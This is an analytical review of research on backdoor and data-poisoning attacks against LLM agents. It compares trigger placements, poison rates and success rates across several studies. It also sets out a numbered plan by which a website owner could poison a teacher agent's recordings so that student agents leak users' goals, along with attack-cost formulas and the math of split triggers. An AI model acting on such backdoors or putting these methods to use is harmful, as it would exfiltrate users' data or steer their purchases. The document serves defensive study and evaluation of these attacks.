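Yang and colleagues also report that the observation attack generally disrupts normal work less than the query attack does. They attribute this to the agent's first thought and action staying ordinary, so an unrelated task starts correctly. A query attack trains the agent to change its first step, and that change could affect other requests.

The mechanism is reasonable, but the measurements support it only weakly. The tests covered shopping without sneakers and the five other kinds of task in AgentInstruct. Averaged over the six poison levels, agents with the observation trigger did better than those with the query trigger on household tasks, knowledge-graph questions and shopping, where they scored 61.7 out of 100 compared with 61.0. They did worse on web navigation, operating-system tasks and database tasks.

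Adding harmless examples changed success rates by similar amounts. To isolate the effect of extra data, the researchers trained two clean models on 50 additional unpoisoned trajectories. Success on household tasks fell from 86% to 82% in one model and to 80% in the other. Differences of a few points between the backdoored agents may therefore be unrelated to the trigger's position.

The attack had a clearer effect on requests for sneakers. The clean model scored 64 out of 100 on the observation tests, the one trained on 50 extra harmless trajectories scored 55, and the one trained on 50 poisoned trajectories scored 40. The poisoned agents still completed 89% of the tasks, compared with 86% for the clean models, so a developer who counted only finished purchases would have seen nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues say the scores fell because the brand's shoes were often not the best match, and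 because an agent that found only unsuitable ones could keep clicking between pages until it ran out of turns.

When the training data included general conversations, performance on ordinary shopping also fell. On requests unrelated to sneakers, the clean agent scored 53, while the agents with the observation and query triggers both scored about 44. A developer with a clean model for comparison might have noticed this loss without knowing anything about the trigger, but most people who download a finished model don't have one.

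### Tests in which the brand always appears

Yang and colleagues kept only test requests whose search results included Adidas, so the 78% doesn't account for how often the brand appears in ordinary searches. If it appeared in half of them, for example, the backdoored agent would make the biased purchase in about 39% of sneaker requests.

The query attack needs no such correction, because a request for sneakers contains its trigger by definition. The difference between the two attacks could therefore be larger in practice than in the table. However, a seller can make the brand appear more often by listing more products, while only the user decides what the request says.

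According to the paper's appendix, the selected requests were also supposed to be ones where the clean models would not choose Adidas. Yet the clean models chose Adidas in 7% and 9% of the tests, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The screening may have used other runs or another version of the model. Leaving out requests where Adidas is the natural choice makes the backdoor's effect look larger than it would be across all searches that return the brand, because in the omitted cases the backdoored agent would often have bought the same shoes as a clean one.

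Because of this selection, the two attacks also used partly different requests for training and testing. The clean model scored about the same on both test sets (65 and 64), so they were probably similar in difficulty. But the researchers could not compare the two triggers on the same request, which would have measured the difference more precisely.

### Planted products and planted buttons

Wang and colleagues found much higher rates in their two web tasks. Across the three models and two training methods, the agent bought the planted product in 94% to 100% of shopping tests and clicked the planted button in 91% to 100% of navigation tests. The models without the backdoor never did either. On clean shopping tasks, the backdoored agents took the correct steps 86% to 99% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for the models without it.

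The poison rate behind these results is uncertain. The paper's description of the experiment gives it as 50% of the training data, but a table reports results for ChatGLM3-6B at poison rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, and the 100% rows are identical to that model's main results. The group may have set aside half of the data for poisoning and called using all of that half "100%", but the paper defines the rate as the proportion of backdoor data in the training data. It also says that the training data included clean examples, which a rate of 100% would rule out.

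| Poison rate as stated | Planted product in search results | Planted button in web page | Phrase in user's instruction (operating system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% / 100% | 91% / 100% | 35% / 100% |
| 60% | 94% / 97% | 100% / 100% | 70% / 100% |
| 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 85% / 100% |

*ASR for ChatGLM3-6B. The first value in each cell is for AdaLoRA and the second for QLoRA.*

The main conclusion holds however the uncertainty is resolved, because even the lowest rate produced an ASR of at least 86% in the web tasks. The absence of false triggers is harder to interpret, because a developer would expect a model trained only on poisoned trajectories to misfire. The ordinary steps before the trigger in each trajectory may have taught the model when to behave normally.

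### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the poison rate. Yang and colleagues poisoned at most one in eight of their shopping examples, while Wang and colleagues poisoned at least one in five. But the number of poisoned examples may have been similar. If Wang and colleagues used 80% of the 351 shopping trajectories for training, as they state, a 20% poison rate means about 56 poisoned examples. The ASR with that many was 86% or 100%, depending on the training method, while Yang and colleagues got 78% with 50 examples.

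The relation between trigger and payload probably matters more. In both of the second group's web tasks, the trigger is the item that the agent must click. The model has to recognise a fixed item that never occurs in the clean data and repeat its name in the next action, which is easy to learn. In the Adidas attack, the trigger is a property that different products share. The agent must connect the brand name in a title with the right product, click on it, choose a size and colour, and complete the purchase. The clean trajectories also include Adidas products, but the brand has no special significance there.

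The tasks also differ in how many choices the agent must get right. A navigation agent that picks from a short list of options can carry out its payload with one correct choice, but a shopping agent needs several steps, and an error in any of them can prevent the purchase.

The operating-system task reverses the order that Yang and colleagues found. With AdaLoRA and the lowest poison rate, the phrase in the user's instruction activated the backdoor in only 35% of tests, while the triggers in web pages worked in 86% and 91%. If position alone determined the difficulty, the phrase in the instruction should have been the easiest to learn. But its payload was a command that was unrelated to the user's task and absent from the input, so the model had to reproduce it from training. This comparison suggests that the payload can matter more than the trigger's position, but the tasks differ in many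 ways, so it doesn't prove that observation triggers are easier to learn.

The training method can also hide such differences. With QLoRA, the same operating-system data produced an ASR of 100% at every poison rate. Because the two studies used different training methods, any comparison between them includes the effect of that difference, which neither group measured.

A high poison rate is realistic for an attacker who trains and publishes a model. Li and colleagues, who later tested a defence on three other models, also poisoned half of their data because they assumed that the attacker fully controls training. A supplier who contributes a few trajectories to a developer's larger collection lacks that control, so the experiments with 5 to 50 examples are a better guide to that case. Li and colleagues mention triggers in the environment, but the triggers in their experiments were all words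 in the user's instruction, including "sneaker" for the shopping task.

### Trigger position in newer models

Liu and Yan put the trigger in the user's message in most of their experiments with backdoors that activate in compressed models, but moved it to a tool output in a further test with the 2026 model Qwen3.5-9B. The compressed model carried out the payload in all 30 runs with the trigger and in none of the 30 runs with a clean tool output. The uncompressed model never carried it out. With only 30 triggered runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 90%, but this test did not show the 22-point deficit from the Adidas experiment.

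The format of the training data may partly explain the difference between the studies. Liu and Yan put the records of earlier tool calls into the user's turn. A model trained this way may learn little distinction between text from the user and text from a tool, so a trigger learned in one place could then work in the other. But AgentInstruct also stores observations in the user role, so the format cannot be the whole explanation. The newer experiment also had a simpler payload, a single tool call that a program could check automatically.

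Their test shows how well a backdoor responds to a trigger in a tool output. It does not show how many poisoned examples an attacker needs for each trigger position, which the 2024 comparison tried to measure. Syros and colleagues tested working coding agents with triggers that arrived as file names or file contents. They varied the kind of observation and put no trigger in the request.

A trigger's position within a single prompt seems to matter little for chat models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) placed triggers at the beginning, middle and end of harmful requests to two backdoored models and found that position had a minimal effect on the response. One of them was LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the model used in the Adidas experiment, so it is less likely that this model has trouble detecting a trigger in an unusual place. But detecting a trigger in a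 prompt of a few sentences is much easier than detecting one in a long results page that arrives after the agent has already acted.

Triggers in the request or the developer's instructions now often achieve an attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into Qwen3-8B with triggers such as a place name, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. They report an ASR of about 100% and a false-trigger rate of 0%. None of the triggers they list comes from a tool output. Since an eight-billion-parameter model can learn these fairly abstract triggers, it seems likely that it could also learn to respond to a brand name on a page, but they did not test this directly.

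*BackdoorAgent* (2026) tests triggers more systematically. Its framework divides an agent into planning, memory and tool use, introduces a trigger at one of these stages and records how the effect spreads through the rest of the run. Researchers can therefore compare a trigger in a tool output with one in the agent's memory within the same system. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) combines triggers in different places, using a phrase in the user's request and later signals in an online store's pages to steer the agent.

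### Small models and fixed tests

The 2024 experiments used models with six to thirteen billion parameters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models or other tasks could give different results. It is hard to predict whether larger models would be easier or harder to attack. A more capable model should be better at finding a brand name on a crowded page, which would help the attacker. But it may also be better at choosing the product that suits the user, which would make that behavior harder to change with poisoned examples. The newer experiments used models with four to nine billion parameters, so they do not show which effect is stronger in larger models.

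The test sets were also small. The ASRs that Wang and colleagues report for shopping are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests that there were 36 test tasks. An ASR of 94% would then mean 34 successes in 36 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 98%. Their scores on clean navigation tasks are all multiples of 1/13, which suggests that there were only 13 tasks and that a single one would change the score by almost eight points. The paper reports averages over five runs, but repeating the same few tasks does not show how the agent behaves on others.

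Both groups also drew their tasks from AgentInstruct, so their findings that observation triggers work are less independent than they appear. Training and test examples shared the same store, page format and style of request. An agent could have learned to respond to a brand name only at a certain place in a WebShop results page, and might not recognise it on another site. Syros and colleagues addressed this problem for coding agents by testing on repositories and tasks different from those in their poisoned training data.

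A fixed test set also contains no sellers who react to the agent. On a real marketplace, a company that learned of the preference could add the brand name to its own product titles, and the agent might then buy from a seller who had nothing to do with the attack. The published tests don't separate a response to the brand name from a response to the brand's genuine products. A further test could add the brand name to an unrelated shoe and count how often the agent buys it.

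## Experiments in which training data are poisoned through the web

In the 2024 shopping experiments, the researchers wrote the poisoned examples and added them to the training data themselves, which a website owner normally can't do. But many developers now collect training data by recording what an agent does as it browses, so a site the agent visits can influence the recordings. The same site can later show the trigger to agents trained on those recordings. Boisvert and colleagues, from ServiceNow Research, the Quebec AI institute Mila and several universities, tested this attack and compared it with two others, in which the attacker supplies the data or the model directly.

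An attacker might not need an agent to visit their pages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who only publishes documents. The attack works if a developer includes those documents in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages.

### How one page can plant and fire a backdoor

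Suppose a developer wants a small, cheap web agent. A strong model, the teacher, carries out tasks on websites while the harness records its trajectories. The developer then fine-tunes a smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. An attacker who owns one of the websites could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker adds a trigger and an injected instruction to a page. The instruction might tell the agent to send the user's goal to an outside server before continuing.
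2. The teacher opens the page, obeys the instruction and then finishes its task.
3. The developer's quality filter accepts the trajectory because the task succeeded.
4. The student learns to send the goal after reading such a page.
5. Months later, a customer's agent that runs on the student opens a page with the trigger and sends the customer's goal to the attacker.

Boisvert and colleagues write the altered page as $o^{\dagger} = (o, t, j)$, where $o$ is the page's ordinary content, $t$ is the trigger and $j$ is the injected instruction. The attacker chooses $j$ so that the teacher very probably responds with the attacker's action $a^{\dagger}$. The pair $(o^{\dagger}, a^{\dagger})$ then enters the training data, even though the attacker has no access to the dataset. The group calls this environment poisoning. It can change every copy of the student, whereas an ordinary prompt injection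 affects only the runs in which an agent reads it.

### The benchmarks and the payload

The researchers used two benchmarks, τ-Bench and WebArena-Lite. In τ-Bench, the agent works in customer service and calls tools to look up customers and change orders, while another model plays the customer. τ-Bench has 115 test tasks for a shop and 25 for an airline, and WebArena-Lite has 165 web-browsing tasks. The researchers ran each τ-Bench task three times and each WebArena-Lite task twice, for a total of 345 shop runs and 330 web runs.

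The payload was a call to a tool that sends data to the attacker's server. The agent leaked the customer's details in customer service tasks and the user's goal in web tasks. Boisvert and colleagues argue that many products already include such a tool, and that an attacker could otherwise choose another payload, such as deleting data or changing permissions.

### Poisoned examples from a data supplier

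In the simplest of the three attacks, a supplier gives the developer poisoned examples. The researchers made such examples for customer service and the web, using observation triggers in both. For customer service, they had Qwen 2.5 72B work through 500 training tasks ten times and kept the successful runs, which gave 4,000 examples. To poison an example, they added a sentence resembling a routine privacy notice to the record that a tool returned, and made the leak the agent's next action. For the web, they took a dataset of 45,000 pairs, each a page and the action that followed. They copied some of the pairs, added a passage about website accessibility to the page, and replaced the action with the leak.

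| Poison rate (share of training examples) | Qwen 2.5 3B, customer service | Qwen 2.5 7B, customer service | Qwen 2.5 7B, web |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.0% / – | 22.6% / – | 11.1% / – |
| 0% | 36.8% / – | 41.7% / – | 17.5% / – |
| 5% | 33.0% / 47.0% | 35.4% / 99.7% | 17.1% / 99.0% |
| 25% | 34.5% / 99.7% | 36.5% / 100% | 18.0% / 100% |
| 50% | 29.6% / 100% | 39.1% / 100% | 16.2% / 39.8% |

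*The first value in each cell is task success and the second is the ASR.*

Seven of the nine attack success rates are far above the 78% that Yang and colleagues reached with their brand-preference payload. The payload here is probably easier to learn because the agent makes a single fixed tool call as soon as it reads the trigger.

The ASR in the last cell is low because of which saved version of the model the researchers chose. They picked the one with the best task success, as a developer would. Other versions from the same training run had an ASR of 100%.

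The group found no false triggers in any of these configurations, but each test had about 345 runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%.

Larger models were no safer. At a poison rate of 5% in customer service, Qwen 2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also had an ASR of 99.7%, while the smallest model, with three billion, reached only 47%. For this payload, at least, larger models' greater ability to pick up a signal seems to help the attacker more than their better judgement helps the user.

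A backdoor learned from shop tasks also worked in airline tasks, though less reliably. With 5% poisoned shop data, the seven-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of airline runs and the three-billion-parameter model in 1%. With 50% poisoned data, the rates were 98% and 55%. An attacker who doesn't know what the agent will be used for would therefore need more poisoned examples or a larger target model.

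The ASR depended heavily on the wording of the trigger. On the web benchmark, at a poison rate of 5%, a passage of ordinary prose about 100 tokens long gave an ASR of 98.2%, while a string of random identifiers of the same length gave 8.4%. Raising the poison rate to 25% increased the random string's ASR to 59%, but task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. A random string is very unlikely to appear on a page by accident, but using one requires more poisoned data and makes the agent visibly worse. The rare strings that worked well in the earlier chat experiments were short, so this string's length may partly explain its lower ASR.

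The payload also affected the results. When the researchers trained the web agent to go to the attacker's website instead of leaking the goal, the attack success rate was 69% and task success fell to 5%. An agent can continue its task after leaking the goal, but redirection leaves it on the wrong site.

### Whether poisoned agents work better

Boisvert and colleagues write that the backdoored models consistently outperform the original ones on ordinary tasks, so a developer might welcome the poisoned data as an improvement. This is true compared with the models before any fine-tuning, but not compared with models fine-tuned on clean data alone. In customer service, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 22.6% before fine-tuning, 35.4% after fine-tuning with 5% poisoned data, and 41.7% after fine-tuning on clean data. All six poisoned models scored 2 to 7 percentage points below the clean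 model of the same size on these tasks. The standard error of each score is about 2.6 points, so most of the individual gaps could be chance, although it is suggestive that all six go the same way. On web tasks, the poisoned and clean models performed practically equally.

The gain comes entirely from the clean examples in the mixture, but the higher score can still mislead a developer who buys a dataset and trains on it.

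### The claim of 80% leakage from 2% of the data

This work is best known for finding that poisoning as little as 2% of the data makes an agent leak confidential information in over 80% of runs. The web results support this finding, with 454 poisoned examples (1% of the data) giving an attack success rate of 99.1%. The smallest number at which the backdoor fired at all was 225 examples (0.5%).

In customer service, the attack success rate was zero with 40 poisoned examples, 1.02% with 80 (2% of the data), and 97.13% with 100 (2.5%). Read literally, the claim that poisoning 2% of the data gives an 80% success rate is wrong for this benchmark, though the attacker would have needed only 20 more examples. Boisvert and colleagues presented the work at a conference in May 2026, and in the abstract for that version they kept the 80% but replaced the 2% with "a small number of demonstrations".

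The exact threshold deserves little weight. The published margins of error match the chance variation between test runs, so they don't include the effect of training on a different set of poisoned examples. Muhamed and colleagues found that the choice of poisoned examples alone could move the ASR of their shopping agent from zero to 84%. The two percentages also count different things, since a web example is a single page with the next action, while a customer-service example seems to be a whole conversation.

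### Clean training after the attack

In the second attack, the attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. The researchers started from models trained on heavily poisoned data (50% of the examples for customer service, 25% for web tasks). For customer service, the developer used 70 clean airline examples and between 930 and 4,930 clean examples of general tool use, and the ASR stayed above 90%. For web tasks, the developer used the original dataset with every poisoned example removed, which should make the backdoor unlikely to survive, but the ASR stayed at 100%.

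Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. A customer-service model trained at a 5% poison rate received rewards for completing 200 clean tasks. After three passes through the tasks, its task success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its attack success rate (ASR) had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

The toy model shows why clean data has so little effect. Examples without the trigger leave $w$, the effect of the trigger, unchanged. They can only lower $b$, the general tendency to choose the payload, which is already low. To reduce $w$, the developer would need examples in which the trigger appears and the agent behaves normally, which they can't write without knowing the trigger. Real models share parameters between many functions, so clean training could disturb a backdoor indirectly, but in these experiments it hardly did.

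Reinforcement learning has the same gap, because an agent that never encounters the trigger never carries out the payload, so the reward can't penalise that behaviour. Boisvert and colleagues point out that rewarding only the outcome is also a problem, because an agent that leaks the data and then completes the task still receives the full reward.

### Results from a poisoned collection environment

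For environment poisoning, the researchers changed what the teacher saw instead of editing the dataset. In customer service, they put the injected instruction into the output of a logging tool the agent used. On the web, they inserted it into pages during data collection with NNetNav, an existing method in which hundreds of explorer agents with different invented personalities browse websites. Every four steps, another model reads a summary of what the explorer has done and writes a goal that would fit. A further model judges whether the trajectory makes sense for that goal, and the developer keeps those with high scores. All of these roles ran on Llama 3.1 70B.

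The attacker's action appeared in 200 of the resulting 4,000 customer service examples (5%) and 1,242 of the 54,000 web examples (2.3%). Boisvert and colleagues call these percentages environment injection rates, but they are poison rates in the usual sense, because they are shares of the final dataset. They do not measure how many pages carried the injection or how often the teacher followed it.

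| Student | Task success before and after training | ASR before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, customer service | 22.6% → 43.8% | 17% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 0.6% → 16.3% | 41% → 91.7% |

To measure ASR, the researchers inserted the whole injected text into the page again, not just the trigger $t$, and counted how often the student obeyed. The ASR column has values for the untrained students because they also obeyed such text, in 17% and 41% of runs. The experiment therefore shows that a poisoned collection environment can make a student far more vulnerable to one particular prompt injection. It does not show that the trigger alone would activate the backdoor, which an attacker would need to get past a filter that looks for instructions.

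The toy model suggests that the trigger alone could be much weaker. Let $g = 1$ if the page contains the injected instruction and $g = 0$ if it doesn't, and let $k$ be the effect of that instruction:

$$p = \sigma(b + wx + kg).$$

In every poisoned example, the trigger and the instruction appear together, so $x = g = 1$. The derivatives with respect to $w$ and $k$ are then both $p - y$, so training raises both by the same amount $\delta$. But $k$ starts higher because the student already tends to obey instructions.

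Suppose $b$ stays at −6 and the untrained student obeys the injection 17% of the time, which makes $k$ about 4.4 at the start. For the full text to work 99% of the time after training, $\delta$ must be about 3.1. The trigger alone then works with probability $\sigma(-6 + 3.1)$, or about 5%. Apart from the 17%, these numbers are invented, and a large model may split what it learns differently between the trigger and the rest of the text. But the example shows how a student can score close to 100% in the published test and still hardly react to the trigger alone.

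A developer who finds injected instructions in the recordings should therefore discard the whole example. If a cleaning program deleted only the instruction and left the trigger and the leak, the example would have $x = 1$, $g = 0$ and $y = 1$, and the student would learn to respond to the trigger alone.

The untrained web student is also a weak baseline. It completed only 0.6% of its tasks, so it could barely operate a browser, and it may sometimes have failed to obey the injection because it couldn't produce a valid command. Part of the rise from 41% to 91.7% could therefore reflect greater skill with the browser. A student trained on clean recordings and then shown the same injection would be a better comparison.

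### What the website attack requires

The teacher has to obey the injected instruction often enough. If the teacher records $M$ steps, a share $\alpha$ of them on pages with the injection, obeys in a share $\beta$ of those cases, and the filter keeps a share $\gamma$ of the results, the number of poisoned examples is

$$P = M\alpha\beta\gamma.$$

Suppose $M = 54{,}000$ and the target is 454 poisoned examples, which gave an ASR of 99.1% when the researchers inserted them directly. If the teacher follows the injection half the time and the filter keeps half of the results, the injection has to be on about 3.4% of the pages visited. With the same filter and a teacher that follows it only 2% of the time, that share rises to 84%. The attack therefore depends heavily on how often the teacher follows the injection. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and a developer whose teacher resists injection better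 would collect fewer poisoned examples from the same pages.

Controlling a large enough share of the pages is itself difficult. In their closed test environment, the researchers could place the injection anywhere. On the open web, the owner of one site sees only a small part of a large collection run, and Boisvert and colleagues imagine an attacker with a large pool of websites. The attack looks more practical for a tool that the teacher calls in many tasks, such as the researchers' logging tool, or for a narrow collection run on a few sites.

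The poisoned trajectory must also pass the quality filter. In the web experiment, 1,242 examples got past both the model that wrote the goals and the model that judged the trajectories. The filter's design may have helped, because the first model writes the goal to fit what the explorer did and can describe an odd detour as part of the task. Both models were also the same as the teacher that had just accepted the instruction. A filter that checks only whether the task succeeded would not remove runs that contain a leak, since the agent finishes its work afterwards. It would probably remove most redirected runs, because few of them succeed. The researchers also screened the examples with general-purpose guardrail models, but enough poisoned examples got through to make an attack plausible.

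Finally, for the attack to work, an agent that runs on the student must encounter the trigger again. The test guaranteed this by inserting the text, so the 91.7% does not measure how often it would happen in practice. A site owner has an advantage over a data supplier because developers collect recordings on the kinds of sites where they expect their agents to work. The customers' agents are therefore likely to visit similar pages, perhaps the same ones. But the owner has to keep the text online until the student is in use, and the deployed agent needs the same tool as the teacher. Boisvert and colleagues note that an action outside the harness's permitted set produces an error.

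### Documents that state the rule in prose

Pretraining poisoning requires neither a teacher nor an injection. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attacker adds documents to the pretraining text and has no influence on anything afterwards. The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with the Qwen3 architecture) on about 100 billion tokens of web text, of which the poisoned documents made up 0.1%. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on shell tasks. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change what this command does at any time by editing the script.

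One study compared two kinds of document. A demonstration imitates a conversation in which the user's turn contains the trigger and the assistant answers with the payload. A declaration states the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change that mentions in passing which command goes with which signal. Declarations worked much better. With the more successful of two triggers, the largest agent produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts after training on declarations, compared with 3.2% after training on demonstrations.

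Hu and colleagues suggest that a declaration gives the model a belief about the world, which later training leaves uncorrected, while a demonstration teaches a habit of answering that clean conversations can overwrite. They did not measure beliefs directly, and a simpler explanation is that the demonstrations tied the payload to particular conversation formats. The researchers left the developer's format out of the poisoned documents because an attacker wouldn't know it. Declarations are written in prose, which depends less on the format. Under either explanation, a developer who searches pretraining text for suspicious agent transcripts would miss the declarations, which are more dangerous.

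The backdoor survived all three stages of clean training, and it was mostly invisible until the first, SFT. With the more successful trigger, the largest model's average rate was 30.2% after pretraining, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across training runs. It rose to 92.0% after SFT and hardly changed after that. The rate probably rose because a model fresh from pretraining can't yet answer in the agent's format, and clean training teaches it the format it needs to act on what it learned. Poisoning did not reduce ordinary ability, as the poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean models 58.3%.

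### Which triggers fired

One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place in text the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name of a targeted company, which would occur naturally on that company's machines.

| Model size | Company path in the user's request | Rare string in text added to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% / 0.7% | 2.1% / 0.1% |
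| 1.7 billion | 51.9% / 10.9% | 4.0% / 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% / 50.9% | 10.5% / 1.8% |

*Results for declarations after all training stages. The first value is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the payload. The second is the share of single attempts that did.*

The second value in each cell corresponds to the ASR in other experiments. Hu and colleagues emphasise the first because an attacker whose trigger reaches many users needs only one success. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of triggering the backdoor, about 44% would have triggered it at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts, and the backdoor failed on the rest in every attempt.

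Neither trigger arrived in a real tool output. The company path was in the user's request. The rare string was in a short block of text, such as a log extract or a chat message, that the researchers appended to the request to imitate a prompt injection. The agent then wrote one command, with no earlier action or observation. The rare string is the closest this study comes to an observation trigger, and its effect was weak. Putting the string at a random place in the request instead made little difference (12.5% of prompts compared with 10.5%), so its position does not explain the weak effect.

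The kind of task may explain more of the gap between 50.9% and 1.8%. The test requests with a company path asked for help setting up machines, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately left out requests to download or install anything, so the payload had nothing to do with the task. The gap therefore combines the effects of the type of trigger, its place and how well the payload fits the request. A rare string on a page of installation instructions might do better than 1.8%.

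False triggers were rare, but they matter when the ASR is so low. On the shell tasks without the rare string, the agents produced the payload in up to 0.06% of attempts. In the earlier hypothetical case of a million runs, 800 of which contain the trigger, an ASR of 1.8% would give about 14 intended firings, while a false-trigger rate of 0.06% would give about 600 unintended ones. For the company path, a useful control would be the same setup requests with another company's paths. The controls that Hu and colleagues describe are ordinary shell tasks, which can't distinguish a reaction to the company's name from a reaction to the kind of request.

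### The number of poisoned documents

A poison rate of 0.1% amounts to about half a million documents in this corpus. An attacker may not need that many if success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes, although the larger models were trained on far more clean text. Their payload changed the text that the model writes, which is simpler than causing an action on someone's computer.

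The toy model makes it plausible that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples, because no amount of clean text changes $w$. The agent fine-tuning results of Boisvert and colleagues loosely support this. Their web dataset was about eleven times the size of their customer-service dataset, but reaching an ASR above 95% took at most 454 poisoned examples on the web dataset, compared with at most 100 on the customer-service dataset. The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish whether the number is constant.

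Hu and colleagues tested 250 poisoned documents in five runs covering all three model sizes and both triggers, and the payload never appeared after any stage of clean training. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent produced the payload at least once on 1.4% of prompts and in 0.07% of single attempts. With 50,000 documents, these figures fell to 0.8% and 0.04%. The researchers attribute the drop to chance because they trained only one model at each level. In another single run, the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the payload on 20.8% of prompts when 50,000 poisoned documents were placed in a smaller corpus, more than the same model averaged with 500,000 in the full corpus.

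So 250 documents are not known to be enough for an agent that must produce a specific command after several stages of further training. A larger fixed number could still be enough for a corpus of any size, but these runs are too few and too erratic to identify it. Whether the number is fixed matters most for large developers. Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, has three trillion tokens, so an attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of it would have to get three billion tokens past the developer's filters. If half a million documents were enough whatever the size of the corpus, the attacker would need about 100 million tokens.

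## Experiments with triggers spread over several observations

In most of the experiments so far, a single signal activated the backdoor. An attacker can also require several signals, so the backdoor is less likely to activate by accident. This design suits agents because they read many pages and files in one run and usually keep them all in context.

### Split triggers, chains and split payloads

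Suppose an attacker wants a shopping agent to buy an overpriced pair of shoes only after three signals have appeared. With a split trigger, one signal could be in a search result, another on a product page and another in a shipping notice. The agent shops normally until all three are in its context. If $T_j$ equals 1 when part $j$ has appeared in an observation and 0 otherwise, the condition for firing is

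$$T = T_1 T_2 \cdots T_m,$$

which equals 1 only when every part is present.

In a chain, each signal makes the agent take an action that leads to the next signal. For example, a signal on the results page makes the agent open a certain product, whose page contains the next signal. The agent misbehaves from the first signal onwards, whereas an agent with a split trigger does nothing unusual until the last part arrives.

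A split payload divides the harmful action instead of the trigger. Two files might each hold half of a command, and a program outside the model then joins the halves and runs them. This doesn't require a backdoor, because an unaltered agent could pass on both halves during its ordinary work. An attacker can also split a backdoor itself into fragments to make it harder for security checks to detect, according to *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025).

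A model can also have several triggers that each work alone. *LoRAScan* (2026) calls this a multi-trigger attack, and calls an attack that needs every part of its trigger a composite attack. An auditor can set off a multi-trigger backdoor by finding any one of its triggers, but a model with a composite trigger behaves normally when the auditor tries only one part.

### How a model learns to require every part

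Poisoned examples that contain all the parts don't teach a model that it needs all of them. The toy model shows why. Give it two parts, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal to 1 when the respective part is present:

$$p = \sigma(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2).$$

Both parts are present in every poisoned example and absent from every clean one. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the training loss depends only on $b$ and the sum $w_1 + w_2$, so every way of dividing that sum between the two weights gives the same loss.

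| $b$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Neither part | Part 1 alone | Part 2 alone | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 5 | 0.7% | 50% | 50% | 99.3% |
| −5 | 0 | 10 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| −15 | 10 | 10 | almost 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

*Probability of the payload for three invented sets of parameters.*

The first two rows fit the training data equally well, but only the last row describes a split trigger. To produce a split trigger, the attacker needs examples in which only one part appears and the agent behaves normally. In an example with only part 1, the derivatives of the loss with respect to $b$ and $w_1$ are both $p$, so training lowers both and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. Examples with both parts raise all three parameters again. Training settles when $b$ is so low that one part alone cannot overcome it. These partial examples serve the same purpose as the counterfactual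 examples that Syros and colleagues used in coding agents.

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested training without partial examples. Each prompt consisted of an instruction and an input text, and the trigger was two common words, one in each part. In one task, the model had to name the emotion in a message, and the payload was the answer "joy". The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with poisoned examples equal to 10% of the original dataset. The word in the input text alone then triggered the payload in 99.96% of tests, and the word in the instruction alone did so in 1.86%. As in the second row of the table, the model had learned one word and ignored the other.

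The backdoor was meant to fire only when one trigger word was in the instruction and the other was in the input text. After the group added training examples that paired a single word with the correct answer, each word alone fired the backdoor in less than 3% of tests. But it still fired in 44% of tests when both words were in the instruction, and in 23% when both were in the input text. Once the group also added examples with misplaced words, the false-trigger rates fell below 2%, no higher than those of a clean model, and the attack success rate was 99.9%. An agent trained to need one signal on a results page and another in a file could similarly fire when both appear on one page.

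A trigger with $n$ parts has $2^n - 2$ incomplete combinations, which is two for two parts, six for three and fourteen for four. Huang and colleagues used five kinds of partial or misplaced examples, each as numerous as the poisoned examples. Their best-known result, an ASR of 100% with 3% poisoned data, therefore also required harmless examples equal to 15% of the dataset. The poison rate excludes these examples because they have no payload, so it understates how much data the attacker has to supply. With half as many of each kind, a single trigger word activated the backdoor in another model, GPT-J-6B, in 35% of tests, compared with 3% for the full number.

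Some parts of a trigger may also be easier for a model to detect than others. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used a trigger that combined a short string with a minimum input length. The training data covered all four combinations of these conditions, and only examples that met both had the payload. The string could still dominate the weaker length signal, and the researchers had to choose their examples with the length threshold in mind. A split trigger that pairs an odd string with an ordinary property of a page could have the same weakness.

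### Signals in different turns of a conversation

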